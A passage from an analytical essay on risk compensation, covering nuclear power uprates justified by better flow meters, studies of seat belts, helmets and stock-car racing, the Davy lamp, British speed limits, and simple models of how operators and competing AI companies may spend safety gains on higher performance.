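| Venturi | 100% | 2% | 1 in 44 | about 1 in 100 |
| Caldon meter | 101.4% | 0.6% | 1 in 44 | about 1 in 740 |
| Caldon's more accurate meter | 101.7% | 0.3% | 1 in 44 | about 1 in 32,000 |

With the best meter and no increase in power, a plant would practically never exceed 102% power. Raising its power returns the chance to 1 in 44, the same as before, so the increase offsets all of the meter's reduction in that risk. But the plant is much less likely than before to exceed 102% by a wide margin.

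The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, similarly argued that a lower chance of exceeding the analysed power made a plant safer. The Commission did not accept that this necessarily followed, because a plant that raises its power runs hotter all the time and other changes may reduce its safety margin. It expected any reduction to be slight. Each extra 1% of power raises the highest cladding temperature in the accident by about 15°F (8°C), so a 1.6% increase adds about 24°F. American rules limit the cladding to 2,200°F.

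This assumes that the 2% covered only measurement error. The 1974 rule allowed for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which could include other things. The Commission searched the old hearing records and found no explanation of why its predecessor had chosen 2%, though an earlier draft had mentioned only instruments. It concluded that the 2% covered only measurement error. It also asked for public comments, and received them from four electricity companies, the Nuclear Energy Institute and Caldon, all of which supported the change and stood to gain from it.

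The Commission's other argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the rule's original intent. Experiments after 1974 suggested that the rule's other pessimistic assumptions overstated the cladding temperature by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit. If so, a reactor that gives up most of its 2% allowance still has a large safety margin.

The Commission also refused to let plants use those other assumptions to excuse an error larger than 2%. A plant that found such an error had to correct the problem, for example by running at lower power in the meantime.

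### Three kinds of uprate

The NRC calls an increase in licensed power an uprate, and its *Power Uprate Process* (2019) describes three kinds. The table gives the limits and the changes each kind usually requires, with numbers and shares calculated from the NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates*.

| Kind of uprate | Size | What changes | Number approved | Share of added heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
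| Measurement uncertainty recapture | under 2%, in practice up to about 1.7% | better feedwater flow measurement | 73 | 14% |
| Stretch | usually up to 7% | instrument settings, within the plant's original design capacity | 65 | 35% |
| Extended | up to 20% so far | major equipment such as turbines, pumps and generators | 34 | 51% |

The NRC's list of uprates, last updated in May 2025, contains 172 from 1977 to November 2021. Together they added 24,089 MW of heat, or about 8,030 MW of electricity, roughly the output of eight large reactors.

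In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set a goal of another 5,000 MW of electricity from uprates by 2030. Better flow meters can't supply much of that. A gain of 16 MW at each of the country's 94 or so reactors would add about 1,500 MW, and most reactors have already used this option. The rest would have to come from larger uprates, which put more strain on equipment.

### Fort Calhoun

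Fort Calhoun was a small reactor near Omaha, Nebraska. In January 2004 the NRC (2004) announced that the plant could safely raise its power by 1.6%, from 1,500 to 1,524 MW of heat, mainly because it would measure its feedwater more accurately.

The plant's owner had chosen Crossflow, an ultrasonic meter sold by Westinghouse. Crossflow sits on the outside of the pipe and times how long swirls in the water take to pass from one ultrasonic beam to another. Engineers then convert the speed of the swirls into the average speed of the water, and the conversion depends partly on the shape of the pipework.

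Tests at the plant showed a small discrepancy in the flow readings, and the owner decided not to raise the power until engineers had resolved it. The NRC extended the 30-day deadline to 15 May. On 5 May, the owner reported that it and the supplier had failed to solve the problems (Omaha Public Power District, *Notification of Technical Issues Associated with License Amendment No. 225*, 2004). Missing the deadline would have broken the terms of the licence, so the owner asked for its old limit back, and the NRC restored it on 14 May. The reactor had run at 1,500 MW on its old instruments throughout (Wang, *Fort Calhoun Station, Unit No. 1*, 2004).

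The owner later planned to apply again, for 1,522 MW and with the same metering technology. NRC staff intended to reject the application, and the plant closed in 2016 without the extra power.

### Plants that ran above their licence

Fort Calhoun's owner found the fault before raising the reactor's power, but the owner of Byron and Braidwood, two plants in Illinois, had already been using Crossflow for about four years. Deposits can build up in a venturi and make it read too high, so operators run the reactor below its licensed power without realising it. Byron and Braidwood used Crossflow to correct the venturi readings and recover the lost output. According to the NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), the agency had not specifically reviewed this use because the owner wasn't asking for a higher power limit.

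In 2003 engineers at Byron compared Crossflow readings from the main feedwater pipe with readings from the four pipes that branch off it, and the two did not agree. The company then reported that Byron's first reactor might have been running about 1.5% above its licensed power, its second about 0.6% above, and one of Braidwood's up to 0.8% above. It cut the power of all three. In February 2004 engineers used a tracer to measure Byron's feedwater flow independently, and the result also differed from Crossflow's.

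Thirty American reactors were using Crossflow, 13 of them to support an uprate. In June 2004, Reyes (2004) wrote in *Status Report on Power Uprates* that the problem had not appeared at the plants that had already raised their power with the meter. Three years later, *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007), an internal NRC staff note, said that Crossflow had led to excess power at six plants. The NRC told operators that flow meters had led some plants to exceed their licensed power by about 2.5%, but that the plants had run safely. It said that Westinghouse had not shown that Crossflow could consistently achieve its claimed accuracy, and in September 2007 it suspended its approval of the report that plants had relied on (NRC, 2007).

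NRC staff saw this as a breach of licence limits "of limited safety concern but with significant economic and political implications". The safety concern was limited at Byron because of the margin in its safety analysis. The licence allowed 3,586.6 MW of heat, so the analysis covered 102% of that, or 3,658 MW. The first reactor would have produced 3,640 MW at 1.5% over its licence, which was still within the analysis.

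If Byron had already used the same meter to justify a 1.6% uprate, operators would have aimed for 3,644 MW, and the same error would have put the reactor at about 3,699 MW, some 40 MW above the level in the analysis. The 2% margin protected Byron from the meter's error because the plant had not given up that margin for an uprate. A plant that gives up margin because of a measurement depends on that measurement being right, just as an AI company would depend on its tests being reliable if it used them to justify giving a system more powers.

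The old instruments failed too. Estrada counted 61 reports of reactors running above their licensed power for a sustained period between 1981 and 1999. In five cases the excess was 2% or more, and one of these, caused by a calculation error, lasted five years. In all five, nobody noticed until someone measured or calculated the power in another way. Caldon was promoting its own meter, which checks its accuracy continuously, but the cases show that venturis did not guarantee accurate power readings either. Byron and Braidwood eventually got their 1.6% uprates in 2014, using a different type of ultrasonic meter made by Caldon's successor company.

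### What the evidence shows about uprated plants

No American reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979, and nearly all uprates came after that. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether uprates changed the risk. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage per year, about 100 reactors running for 40 years would have 0.4 such accidents on average. If uprates made accidents 10% more likely, the average would be 0.44. The chance of seeing no accidents would be about the same in both cases.

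The NRC therefore relies on calculations. It expects measurement and stretch uprates to add little risk, and it formally evaluates the risk of every extended uprate. Calculations can't cover problems that nobody has thought of, so minor damage at uprated plants is useful evidence.

Extended uprates have caused such damage. A reactor that makes 17.8% more heat at the same pressure sends roughly 17.8% more steam through the same pipes. The force of flowing steam grows with the square of its speed, so it rises by about 39%, and parts may also begin to vibrate at a damaging frequency. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Uprates Add Critical Capacity*, written by an engineer at the contractor Bechtel, warns that uprates can speed up pipe corrosion and cause vibration where there was none before.

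Quad Cities, a two-reactor plant in Illinois, received approval in 2001 to raise its reactors' power by 17.8%. About three months after the second reactor moved to the higher power, the steam going to the turbine became wetter than normal. The operators shut the reactor down and found cracks in the steam dryer, which removes water droplets from the steam. They repaired the dryer and returned to the higher power, but the dryer cracked again within a year. An inspection in early 2004 found new cracks, some of them in places that engineers had modified after the earlier failures.

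At the first reactor, a 6-by-9-inch (15 by 23 cm) piece of the dryer broke off, and inspectors never recovered it. Vibration also contributed to the failure of a relief valve, which releases steam when the pressure gets too high. At Dresden, another Illinois plant with a large uprate, two probes in the feedwater system broke.

The NRC saw no immediate danger. A steam dryer is not safety equipment, but loose pieces can damage safety equipment. The agency's independent advisory committee questioned whether the staff understood the cause of the cracks, and worried that nobody had analysed the risk. The company kept the first Quad Cities reactor at its old power after repairing it in November 2003, and returned the second to its old power in March 2004, apart from brief tests. It then promised not to run either reactor at the higher power until it had shown the NRC that doing so was justified.

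These faults are evidence that large uprates used up some margin in ways the original reviews missed. They don't show how much closer the plants came to a serious accident. An uprate can also make an accident worse without making it more likely. A core running at 20% higher power contains about 20% more of the short-lived radioactive material that would cause much of the early harm if it escaped, mostly to people near the plant.

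Some people objected to a plan to raise the power of the Vermont Yankee reactor by 20%. In March 2004 more than 500 people went to a public meeting about it in Vernon, Vermont, and many wanted an independent engineering inspection before the increase. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed to a trial inspection at the plant, and approved the increase two years later.

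## How often do people use up a safety gain by taking more risk?

Air brakes, flight instruments and reactor flow meters are a biased sample of safety devices, because people remember them partly for what trains, aircraft and power plants could do once they had them. Most safety devices are more like seat belts or bicycle helmets, which don't make anything go faster. Studies of these devices usually find that people offset only part of the safety gain by taking more risk, or that any offset is too small to detect. The belief that people offset all of it comes largely from one paper about American cars.

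### Peltzman's claim

In 1966 the US government issued its first safety rules for new cars. Carmakers had to fit seat belts, padded dashboards, dual braking systems, stronger windscreens and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Engineering studies implied that without this equipment, road deaths would be 20% higher.

The economist Sam Peltzman tested that forecast in 1975. Using American accident data from 1947 onwards, he fitted an equation to the years before the rules, with variables such as income, speed, alcohol and the share of young drivers. He then used it to predict how many people would have died afterwards without the rules, and about that many did die. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his most confident finding, that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate". He also found signs that fewer people were dying inside cars while more pedestrians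 were dying, as he would expect if protected drivers had become more aggressive.

His explanation was that drivers trade safety for "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and saved time. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation* turns this into a simple model. Let *r* be the driver's risk of an accident, *v* her driving intensity and *S* the safety of her car, with v = S × r. A car twice as safe lets her drive twice as hard for the same risk. If she maximises (1 − r) × v, which equals S × r × (1 − r), she chooses r = ½ whatever the value of *S*. (The textbook uses an unrealistically high risk to make its graphs readable.) She therefore uses the whole safety gain to drive harder and crashes as often as before, so the offset is 100%.

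That answer depends entirely on the formula for what she wants. Suppose instead that she wants to minimise the sum of her journey time, which is proportional to 1/v, and her risk. She then minimises 1/(S × r) + r, which gives r = 1/√S. Doubling the car's safety now cuts her risk by 29%, rather than the 50% an engineer would expect, so the offset is about 41%. Both drivers are rational. Vrolix (2006) points out in the literature review *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that Peltzman's theory doesn't predict the size of the offset. Peltzman's figure of nearly 100% came from his statistics.

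*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976) was the first published exchange about Peltzman's statistics. Joksch rebuilt the equations for deaths over time and found them too unstable to use for prediction. Some of the variables were correlated, and when several things rise together for twenty years, an equation can't reliably separate their effects on deaths. A small change in the data can then produce a very different forecast.

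Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that the death rates combined road users whom the rules affected differently, including motorcyclists, whose vehicles had none of the new equipment. When he allowed for this and removed some doubtful variables, the same kind of model showed that the rules had saved lives. Using better data, Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, compared 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. About 188,000 people died on American roads in that period, so without the standards deaths would have been about 20% higher, almost exactly as engineers had forecast. Regulated cars were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. However,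 newer cars may have had different kinds of drivers, which Robertson could control for only in part.

Economists who reused Peltzman's approach mostly found smaller offsets than he did. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and added variables for road type, trucks and car weight. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the number of lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. However, Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down*, concluded that the offset was important, though their estimates were imprecise. According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), most such tests found some offset but relied on national or state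 totals, which can't show how any individual drove.

In a 2016 interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would make an undergraduate redo it. He still believed that regulation causes some offsetting behaviour, and said his critics accepted this and disputed only how much.

### Seat belts

Seat-belt laws are a cleaner test of this effect than a package of car rules. A belt cuts a front-seat occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 40 to 50% but does nothing for a pedestrian. If belts make drivers careless, deaths among people outside cars should rise.

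Some early studies found this. Vrolix describes Harvey and Durbin's analysis of Britain's 1983 seat belt law, and an analysis of American state laws by William Evans (not the Leonard Evans who studied antilock brakes) and John Graham.

| Study | Where and when | People in cars | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and Durbin | Britain, 1969–84 | 23% fewer driver casualties | deaths up 8% for pedestrians, 13% for cyclists |
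| William Evans and Graham | US, 1975–87 | 8% fewer deaths | deaths up 9% for pedestrians, 14% for cyclists (states with weaker enforcement) |
| Cohen and Einav | US, 1983–97 | 4 to 6% fewer deaths | no significant change |
| Anderson and colleagues | US, 1983–2019 | 5 to 9% fewer deaths (strictly enforced laws) | no significant change in the main models |

Even the worrying figures imply a modest offset. During the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 people in cars and 5,000 outside them died in crashes each year in the United States. An 8% fall in deaths among people in cars would save 2,800 lives a year, while a 14% rise among people outside them would add 700 deaths, a quarter as many. Those 700 deaths would be external harm, though, since pedestrians and cyclists get no benefit from a driver's seat belt.

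Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), thought that earlier studies of belt use had confused cause and effect. People are more likely to buckle up when the road looks dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. To avoid this problem, they used only the changes in belt use that new laws had caused. States passed these laws at different times, starting with New York in December 1984, so the researchers could compare states while allowing for anything that affected the whole country in a given year. The older method still linked higher belt use to more deaths, but the link disappeared when they made this correction.

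Cohen and Einav estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year. Raising use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000, while the government had forecast 5,536. If riskier driving explained the whole gap, it would have offset 46 to 73% of the forecast gain. But more careless driving should also have killed more people outside cars, and they found no significant increase in those deaths. Cohen and Einav note that cautious people are the most likely to obey a belt law. These people may crash less than average, so the laws could save fewer lives than a forecast based on the average driver, even if nobody drove differently.

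Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and added 22 more years of data. The benefit came mainly from laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Deaths in cars were about 5% lower in the year such a law took effect and nearly 9% lower after four years or more. Some doubt remains about pedestrians, because in some versions of the analysis that gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose after states tightened a weak law, as risk compensation predicts.

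### Helmets and stock cars

Of the 23 studies reviewed by Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019) in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, 18 didn't support the argument, often made by opponents of compulsory helmets, that helmets encourage cyclists to take risks. Three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten of the studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than cyclists without them. The review searched five research databases and included eight surveys, eight studies of crash records and seven experiments.

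Both supporting studies came from the same British laboratory, and neither measured whether helmets change how people ride. In one, a researcher cycled through two English cities and recorded how closely drivers overtook him. They passed slightly closer when he wore a helmet. In the other, people inflated a balloon on a computer screen, and those wearing a bicycle helmet took more chances than those wearing a baseball cap.

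The eighteen negative studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Careful people are probably more likely to choose a helmet, so a survey can find that helmet wearers obey traffic lights whether or not helmets make anyone bolder. Only three studies, all from Norway, measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet. In one of them, 35 people rode 400 metres downhill. Regular helmet users rode more slowly without a helmet, while the others rode at the same speed either way. The reviewers decided not to count this as risk compensation because taking a helmet off is not the same as putting one on. That seems too strict, since a rider who slows down without her helmet may well have been riding faster because of it. She may also just have felt uneasy without something she was used to wearing. A later Norwegian study gave people who didn't normally wear helmets time to get used to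 them, and found no effect on their speed. If helmets do make cyclists take more risk, the effect is probably small.

Stock-car racing is a better place to look for a large increase in risk-taking. A driver who takes more chances may win, and he knows exactly what protects him. Officials make everyone use the safety equipment, and the same people race on the same tracks year after year. Sobel and Nesbit's *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) used records from 1972 to 1993 from NASCAR, the main American series. It found that making the cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving, as quoted in Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Five drivers with long careers in that period also had more accidents as the cars improved, so a change in who was racing doesn't explain the result.

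If "10% safer" means a 10% lower chance of injury in each accident, and drivers have 2% more accidents, then injuries fall by 8.2% (0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918), so the extra accidents offset 18% of the safety gain. Data from 662 later races suggest that accidents rise by as much as 3.8%, which would make the offset about 34%. Sobel called the result "a win-win situation" in Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007), because fans enjoy crashes and fewer drivers would get hurt. His argument leaves out the risk to other people at the track. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk.

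So even drivers whose job rewards risk kept most of the safety gain. The Munich taxi drivers, whose total crashes did not fall with antilock brakes, look unusual.

### The miners' lamp

The Davy lamp is the oldest famous example of a safety device that killed people. Firedamp, a gas that is mostly methane, leaks out of coal seams and can explode when it meets a naked flame. In 1812 an explosion at Felling, in north-east England, killed 92 people. Three years later the chemist Humphry Davy surrounded an oil lamp's flame with fine wire gauze. Gas could pass through the gauze and burn inside, but the metal carried the heat away so quickly that the flame didn't spread to the gas outside. The flame also changed shape as the gas grew thicker, so the lamp could be used to measure the danger.

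Mines began to use the safety lamp in 1816. In 1835 a committee of the House of Commons counted deaths in the Durham and Northumberland coalfield and found 447 in the eighteen years before the lamp and 538 in the eighteen years after it, a rise of 20%. The committee attributed the rise to much higher coal production and to owners using the lamp to work seams they had previously avoided because of gas.

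The second reason has good support. At Wallsend, near Newcastle, the owners worked a notoriously gassy seam that miners could enter only with safety lamps. An explosion there killed 52 people in 1821, and another killed 102 in 1835.

The claim that the lamp caused more deaths than it prevented is much weaker. The two totals differ by 91 deaths, fewer than the Felling explosion alone caused, so one disaster of that size more or less could reverse the comparison. Nobody had to report every death in the years the committee counted, and British law didn't provide for underground inspection of mines until 1850. By modern estimates, the coalfield's output grew by about 30% between the two periods, so deaths per ton may have fallen slightly. Nobody knows how many miners would have died without the lamp, since owners might have dug the gassy seams by candlelight or improved the ventilation. Some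 of the deaths also reflect a lamp that worked less well than people hoped, since its gauze failed in strong draughts and its light was so poor that miners were tempted to open it.

The clearest lesson from the lamp is that the mine owners chose the operating level. They decided which seams to open and earned money from the coal, while the miners took the risk.

### The case for and against risk homeostasis

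In Wilde's theory, each person has a target level of risk that depends on what she expects to gain or lose by being bold or cautious. She compares this target with the risk she perceives, which may be inaccurate until she has learned what a new device does. The theory also applies to a whole population's accidents over years, so drivers can use up a safety gain by driving further as well as by driving faster. Safety measures can still work under this theory if they lower the target, so Wilde proposed rewards for accident-free driving and penalties for crashes.

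His best-known evidence comes from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks, and road deaths also dropped. Accidents returned to their old level within a year or two, as people got used to the new side. Swedes clearly drove more carefully when they felt in danger. But any theory in which people respond to perceived danger predicts this, including theories in which drivers use up only half the benefit of a safety device. The switch also brought no lasting safety improvement for drivers to use up.

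The main objection to Wilde's theory is that nobody has found a way to measure target risk separately from the accidents it is meant to explain. Britain had more than 7,000 road deaths in 1934 and now has fewer than 2,000 a year, despite a much larger population. Wilde could reply that people's target risk fell as they grew richer and had more to lose. Perhaps it did, but if deaths had risen, he could have said that target risk rose.

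To cancel a safety gain exactly, drivers would also need an implausibly fine sense of danger. According to LibreTexts, American roads had 1.17 deaths per 100 million miles in 2017. At that rate, 7,000 people who each drive 12,000 miles a year would together be involved in about one death a year. If a device cut the risk by 20%, it would take about 8,900 drivers to reach one death. A driver might notice a shorter stop or a narrower miss, but she can't feel that difference in risk. The seat-belt results raise a further problem, because the benefit grew over four years, when people should have been learning to offset it by taking more risk.

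A looser theory, from the psychologist Dieter Klebelsberg, fits the evidence better. It distinguishes how safe a road is from how safe it feels. Safety improves when a change increases actual safety more than it increases the feeling of safety, and gets worse when the feeling increases more. The theory allows for an offset of any size, and it suggests looking at what users notice.

### What an enforced limit does

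Britain's speed limits show how much depends on enforcement. Motorists largely ignored the general 20 mph limit, which had been in force since the early 1900s, and Parliament abolished it from the start of 1931. According to the academic blog Crooked Timber, lawless driving led to more than 7,000 deaths in 1934, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists. A 30 mph limit in built-up areas followed in 1935, and deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year.

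Official statistics confirm only the second half of the story. Road deaths in Great Britain fell from 7,305 in 1930, the last year of the old speed limit, to 6,691 in 1931, the first year without it. They didn't pass the 1930 figure until 1934, when they reached 7,343. Abolishing a limit that few people obeyed seems to have made little difference, although the same law introduced compulsory insurance, which may have helped reduce deaths.

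Deaths fell 11% in 1935, to 6,502, even though the new limit began only in March. This time the police enforced it, using unmarked cars to stop speeding drivers, and courts issued more than 75,000 fines in the first calendar year. Deaths then stayed almost flat, at 6,648 in 1938, while the number of vehicles grew from about 2.4 million to 3.1 million. Deaths per vehicle were therefore roughly 30% lower than in 1934.

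We can't attribute the whole fall to the speed limit, because the government also made new drivers pass a test from 1935 and was marking out pedestrian crossings in the same years. But the timing of the fall, and the lack of one under the old limit, fit the idea that a cap holds down the operating level only if someone enforces it. American seat-belt laws also had more effect when strictly enforced, raising belt use by about 22 percentage points, compared with 11 under weak enforcement.

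### When to expect a large offset

Vrolix gives two lists of conditions that make road users more likely to compensate. In James Hedlund's, compensation depends on whether people notice the measure, whether it affects them, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour and how much freedom they have to do so. Rune Elvik adds that people compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for devices that reduce the harm accidents do. The Oslo taxi study and the weak evidence on helmets and belts fit that, since better brakes change every stop while a belt gives a driver no feedback until she crashes. Stock-car drivers are an exception. Equipment that protects them in a crash led them to drive harder, presumably because they knew it well and driving harder could help them win.

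The conditions in the table overlap. For example, private pilots with digital cockpits noticed their screens and could also use them to attempt harder trips. No study has varied the conditions one at a time.

| Condition | Larger offset | Smaller offset | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user notice the device? | Taxi drivers who use their brakes all day | Car owners who don't know what antilock brakes do | Fair: taxis were randomly assigned in Munich, but private drivers were studied separately |
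| Does more risk pay? | Racing drivers, taxi drivers, mine owners | Cyclists in helmets, drivers in seat belts | Fair: racing data are good, and the contrast with ordinary travellers is consistent |
| Who is hurt? | Miners, pit crews and others who didn't choose the operating level | Users who bear the harm themselves | Weak: studies disagree about whether belts endanger pedestrians |
| Does anyone enforce a cap? | Britain's ignored 20 mph limit | Britain's 30 mph limit after 1935, airline weather minimums | Fair: the timing fits, but other safety measures arrived in the same years |

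## When does safer technology raise total risk?

Most offsets measured on roads and racetracks are partial, meaning that riskier driving cancels only some of the safety gain, but they need not be. An operator with a safer machine weighs the benefit of running it harder against the extra accidents. The offset can be anything from 0% to several hundred per cent, depending on how her benefit grows as she runs it harder, and total risk rises when the offset exceeds 100%.

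### One operator

Suppose an operator runs a machine at level *v*, and her chance of an accident in a year is v²/s, where *s* measures how safe the machine is. Doubling *v* quadruples the risk, while doubling *s* halves the risk at any given *v*. An accident costs her 100, so she picks the *v* that maximizes her benefit minus the expected loss of 100v²/s.

If the benefit is 20v, every extra unit is worth the same, as it is for a power plant that sells electricity at a fixed price. She raises v until another unit adds as much expected loss (200v/s) as benefit (20), which happens at v = s/10. With s = 1 she picks 0.1 and has a 1% chance of an accident. With s = 2 she picks 0.2, and the chance is 0.2² ÷ 2, or 2%. Engineers who assumed that she would stay at 0.1 would have forecast 0.5%. Her response therefore added 1.5 percentage points of risk, three times the 0.5-point reduction they expected,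 so the offset is 300%.

The table gives the same calculation for other benefits. In every row she starts at a level of 0.1 with a 1% risk, and then *s* doubles.

| Her benefit | New level | New risk | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20v | 0.2 | 2% | 300% |
| 2 ln v | 0.141 | 1% | 100% |
| a constant minus 0.2/v | 0.126 | 0.79% | 59% |
| any of these, with the level capped at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0% |

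In the uncapped rows, the risk she accepts is proportional to the benefit of raising her level by 1%. That increase raises her risk by about 2% of its current value, and at the level she chooses, the added risk exactly offsets the added benefit. With a benefit of 20v, a 1% increase adds more benefit the higher her level already is, so she accepts more risk as the machine improves. With 2 ln v, it always adds the same benefit, so her risk never changes, like that of the drivers in Peltzman's theory. With the third benefit, it adds less the higher her level is, so her risk falls as the machine improves. The rule doesn't depend on risk growing with the square of the level, and also holds for the cube.

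Driving resembles the third row. On a 10 km trip, going from 50 to 60 km/h saves two minutes, but going from 100 to 110 km/h saves only about half a minute. This may be one reason road users tend to give back only part of a safety gain.

More accidents don't make this operator worse off. In the first row, her benefit minus expected loss rises from 1 to 2, and if nobody else gets hurt, it is hard to object to her choice. She does lose if she believes that *s* has doubled when it hasn't changed. Her real risk then rises to 4% in the first row, 2% in the second and 1.6% in the third, and stays at 1% only under the cap. A safety measure that works less well than its users think raises risk whatever the shape of the benefit, except under the cap. The plants that trusted the Crossflow meter ran above their licensed power for this reason, although their remaining margin was large enough to cover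 the error.

### When other people bear the loss

Now suppose the operator with a benefit of 20v bears only a quarter of the loss, and other people bear the rest. She acts as if the loss from an accident were 25. She picks a level of 0.4 when s = 1, which gives a 16% risk, and 0.8 when s = 2, which gives a 32% risk.

| | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Her benefit | 8 | 16 |
| Expected loss to her | 4 | 8 |
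| Expected loss to others | 12 | 24 |
| Net result for her | 4 | 8 |
| Net result for society | −8 | −16 |

The better machine doubles both her profit and the damage to everyone else. She has good reason to pay for the safety research, even though the others would be better off if she didn't.

To see when this happens, let *a* be the share of the loss that she bears. She picks v = s/(10a), and her risk is s/(100a²). Society's net result is her benefit minus the whole expected loss:

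2s/a − s/a² = s(2a − 1)/a²

Whether society gains from the machine depends only on *a*, the share of the loss she bears. If she bears more than half, society gains, and the gain grows with *s*. If she bears less than half, society is worse off with the machine, and every safety improvement adds to the harm until an accident becomes certain and the formula stops applying. At exactly half, society gains nothing however safe the machine gets.

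An operating cap fixes this. If a regulator had held her at 0.4 while *s* doubled, the risk would have halved to 8% and society's result would have risen from −8 to 0. A cap of 0.2 would have given +2, the best possible result with the better machine. She would choose 0.2 herself if she had to pay for all the harm.

External harm alone doesn't make a safety improvement harmful, though. If her benefit were 2 ln v and she bore a quarter of the loss, her risk would be 4% before and after the improvement. She would gain from the higher level, and the others would be neither better nor worse off. The lack of any gain may matter to them if they were told that the new machine was safer.

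### Two companies in a race

Competition changes the benefit of going faster, because part of what a company gains comes at the expense of its rivals. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential model of this in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model as a race to build a transformative AI system. Each firm can cut safety to improve its chance of winning, which pushes its competitors to cut theirs too. If a disaster follows, every firm ends up with nothing.

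The one-operator calculation extends to two companies competing for a prize worth 8, where each company's chance of winning is its own level divided by the sum of the two levels. An accident still costs 100, and for now each company bears the full cost of its own accidents. When the two levels are equal, a company that raises its level by 1% increases its chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth 0.02. That gain is the same however high the two levels already are, so each company accepts a 1% risk whatever the value of *s*, and the offset is 100%.

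Neither company gains from the improvement, because each still wins half the time and its expected result stays at 4 − 1 = 3. If both had stayed at the old level when *s* doubled, each would have had 3.5. But neither can safely stay there, because the other would gain by speeding up. Companies in this position have a selfish reason to want an enforced cap on both.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe develop this argument more fully in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation's web tool is based on their safety-performance tradeoff model, in which each level of safety limits the performance a company can reach. A safety breakthrough raises that limit, and, as in the two-company example, competition can lead companies to use the whole gain for performance.

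The two-company example also reproduces the model's finding that safety gains persist once companies reach the practical limit of performance. Suppose neither company can exceed a performance level of 0.12. The table compares companies that bear their whole loss with companies that bear a quarter of it.

| Safety of the technology | Companies bearing the whole loss | Companies bearing a quarter |
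|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | level 0.10, risk 1% | level 0.12, risk 1.44% |
| s = 1.44 | level 0.12, risk 1% | level 0.12, risk 1% |
| s = 2 | level 0.12, risk 0.72% | level 0.12, risk 0.72% |

The careless companies would like to go faster but can't, so any safety gain lowers their risk. The more careful companies use up the first 44% improvement entirely by speeding up, and their risk starts to fall only after that. Carelessness is still no advantage, because the careless companies start with higher risk and end with the same risk as the careful ones.

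### Can a race push risk above where it started?

Modeling Cooperation thinks a net rise in risk is very unlikely in practice because that result depends on two restrictive assumptions. The safety improvement must work at every level of performance, and the model must use one particular formula to determine who wins.

The first assumption matters because a company gains less by going further if its safety technique stops working beyond a certain level. But the company has to know where that level is. If it trusts the technique beyond that level, it makes the same mistake as the operator who wrongly believes that *s* has doubled.

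In the two-company example, the result can depend heavily on the formula for winning. Suppose the chance of winning depends on the difference between the companies' speeds, not the ratio. If each extra 0.01 of speed adds about 2.5 percentage points when the companies are equally fast, it is worth 0.2 at any speed, the same as with the benefit of 20v. When *s* doubles, both companies double their speed and their risk rises from 1% to 2%. Each company's expected result falls from 3 to 2, so the safety improvement makes both worse off, even with no harm to outsiders.

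Nobody knows which formula is closer to a real AI race, but it probably depends on how much a small lead is worth. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology and found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning.

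The safety-performance model also treats the limit on performance as fixed. A safety advance might encourage researchers to invent technology that raises the limit, as strong brakes did for engineers who wanted longer trains. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in that case, but less than among companies that start far below the limit.

### When a safety gain tips the decision

In the examples so far, operators move up gradually. A safety gain can also make them start something they would otherwise have avoided. Suppose the operator with a benefit of 20v has to pay 1.5 to set up the machine. With s = 1, she would gain only 1 by running it, so she doesn't run it and there are no accidents. With s = 2, she would gain 2, so she runs it, and the risk rises from zero to 2%. The mine owners who opened gassy seams once they had safety lamps made this kind of decision.

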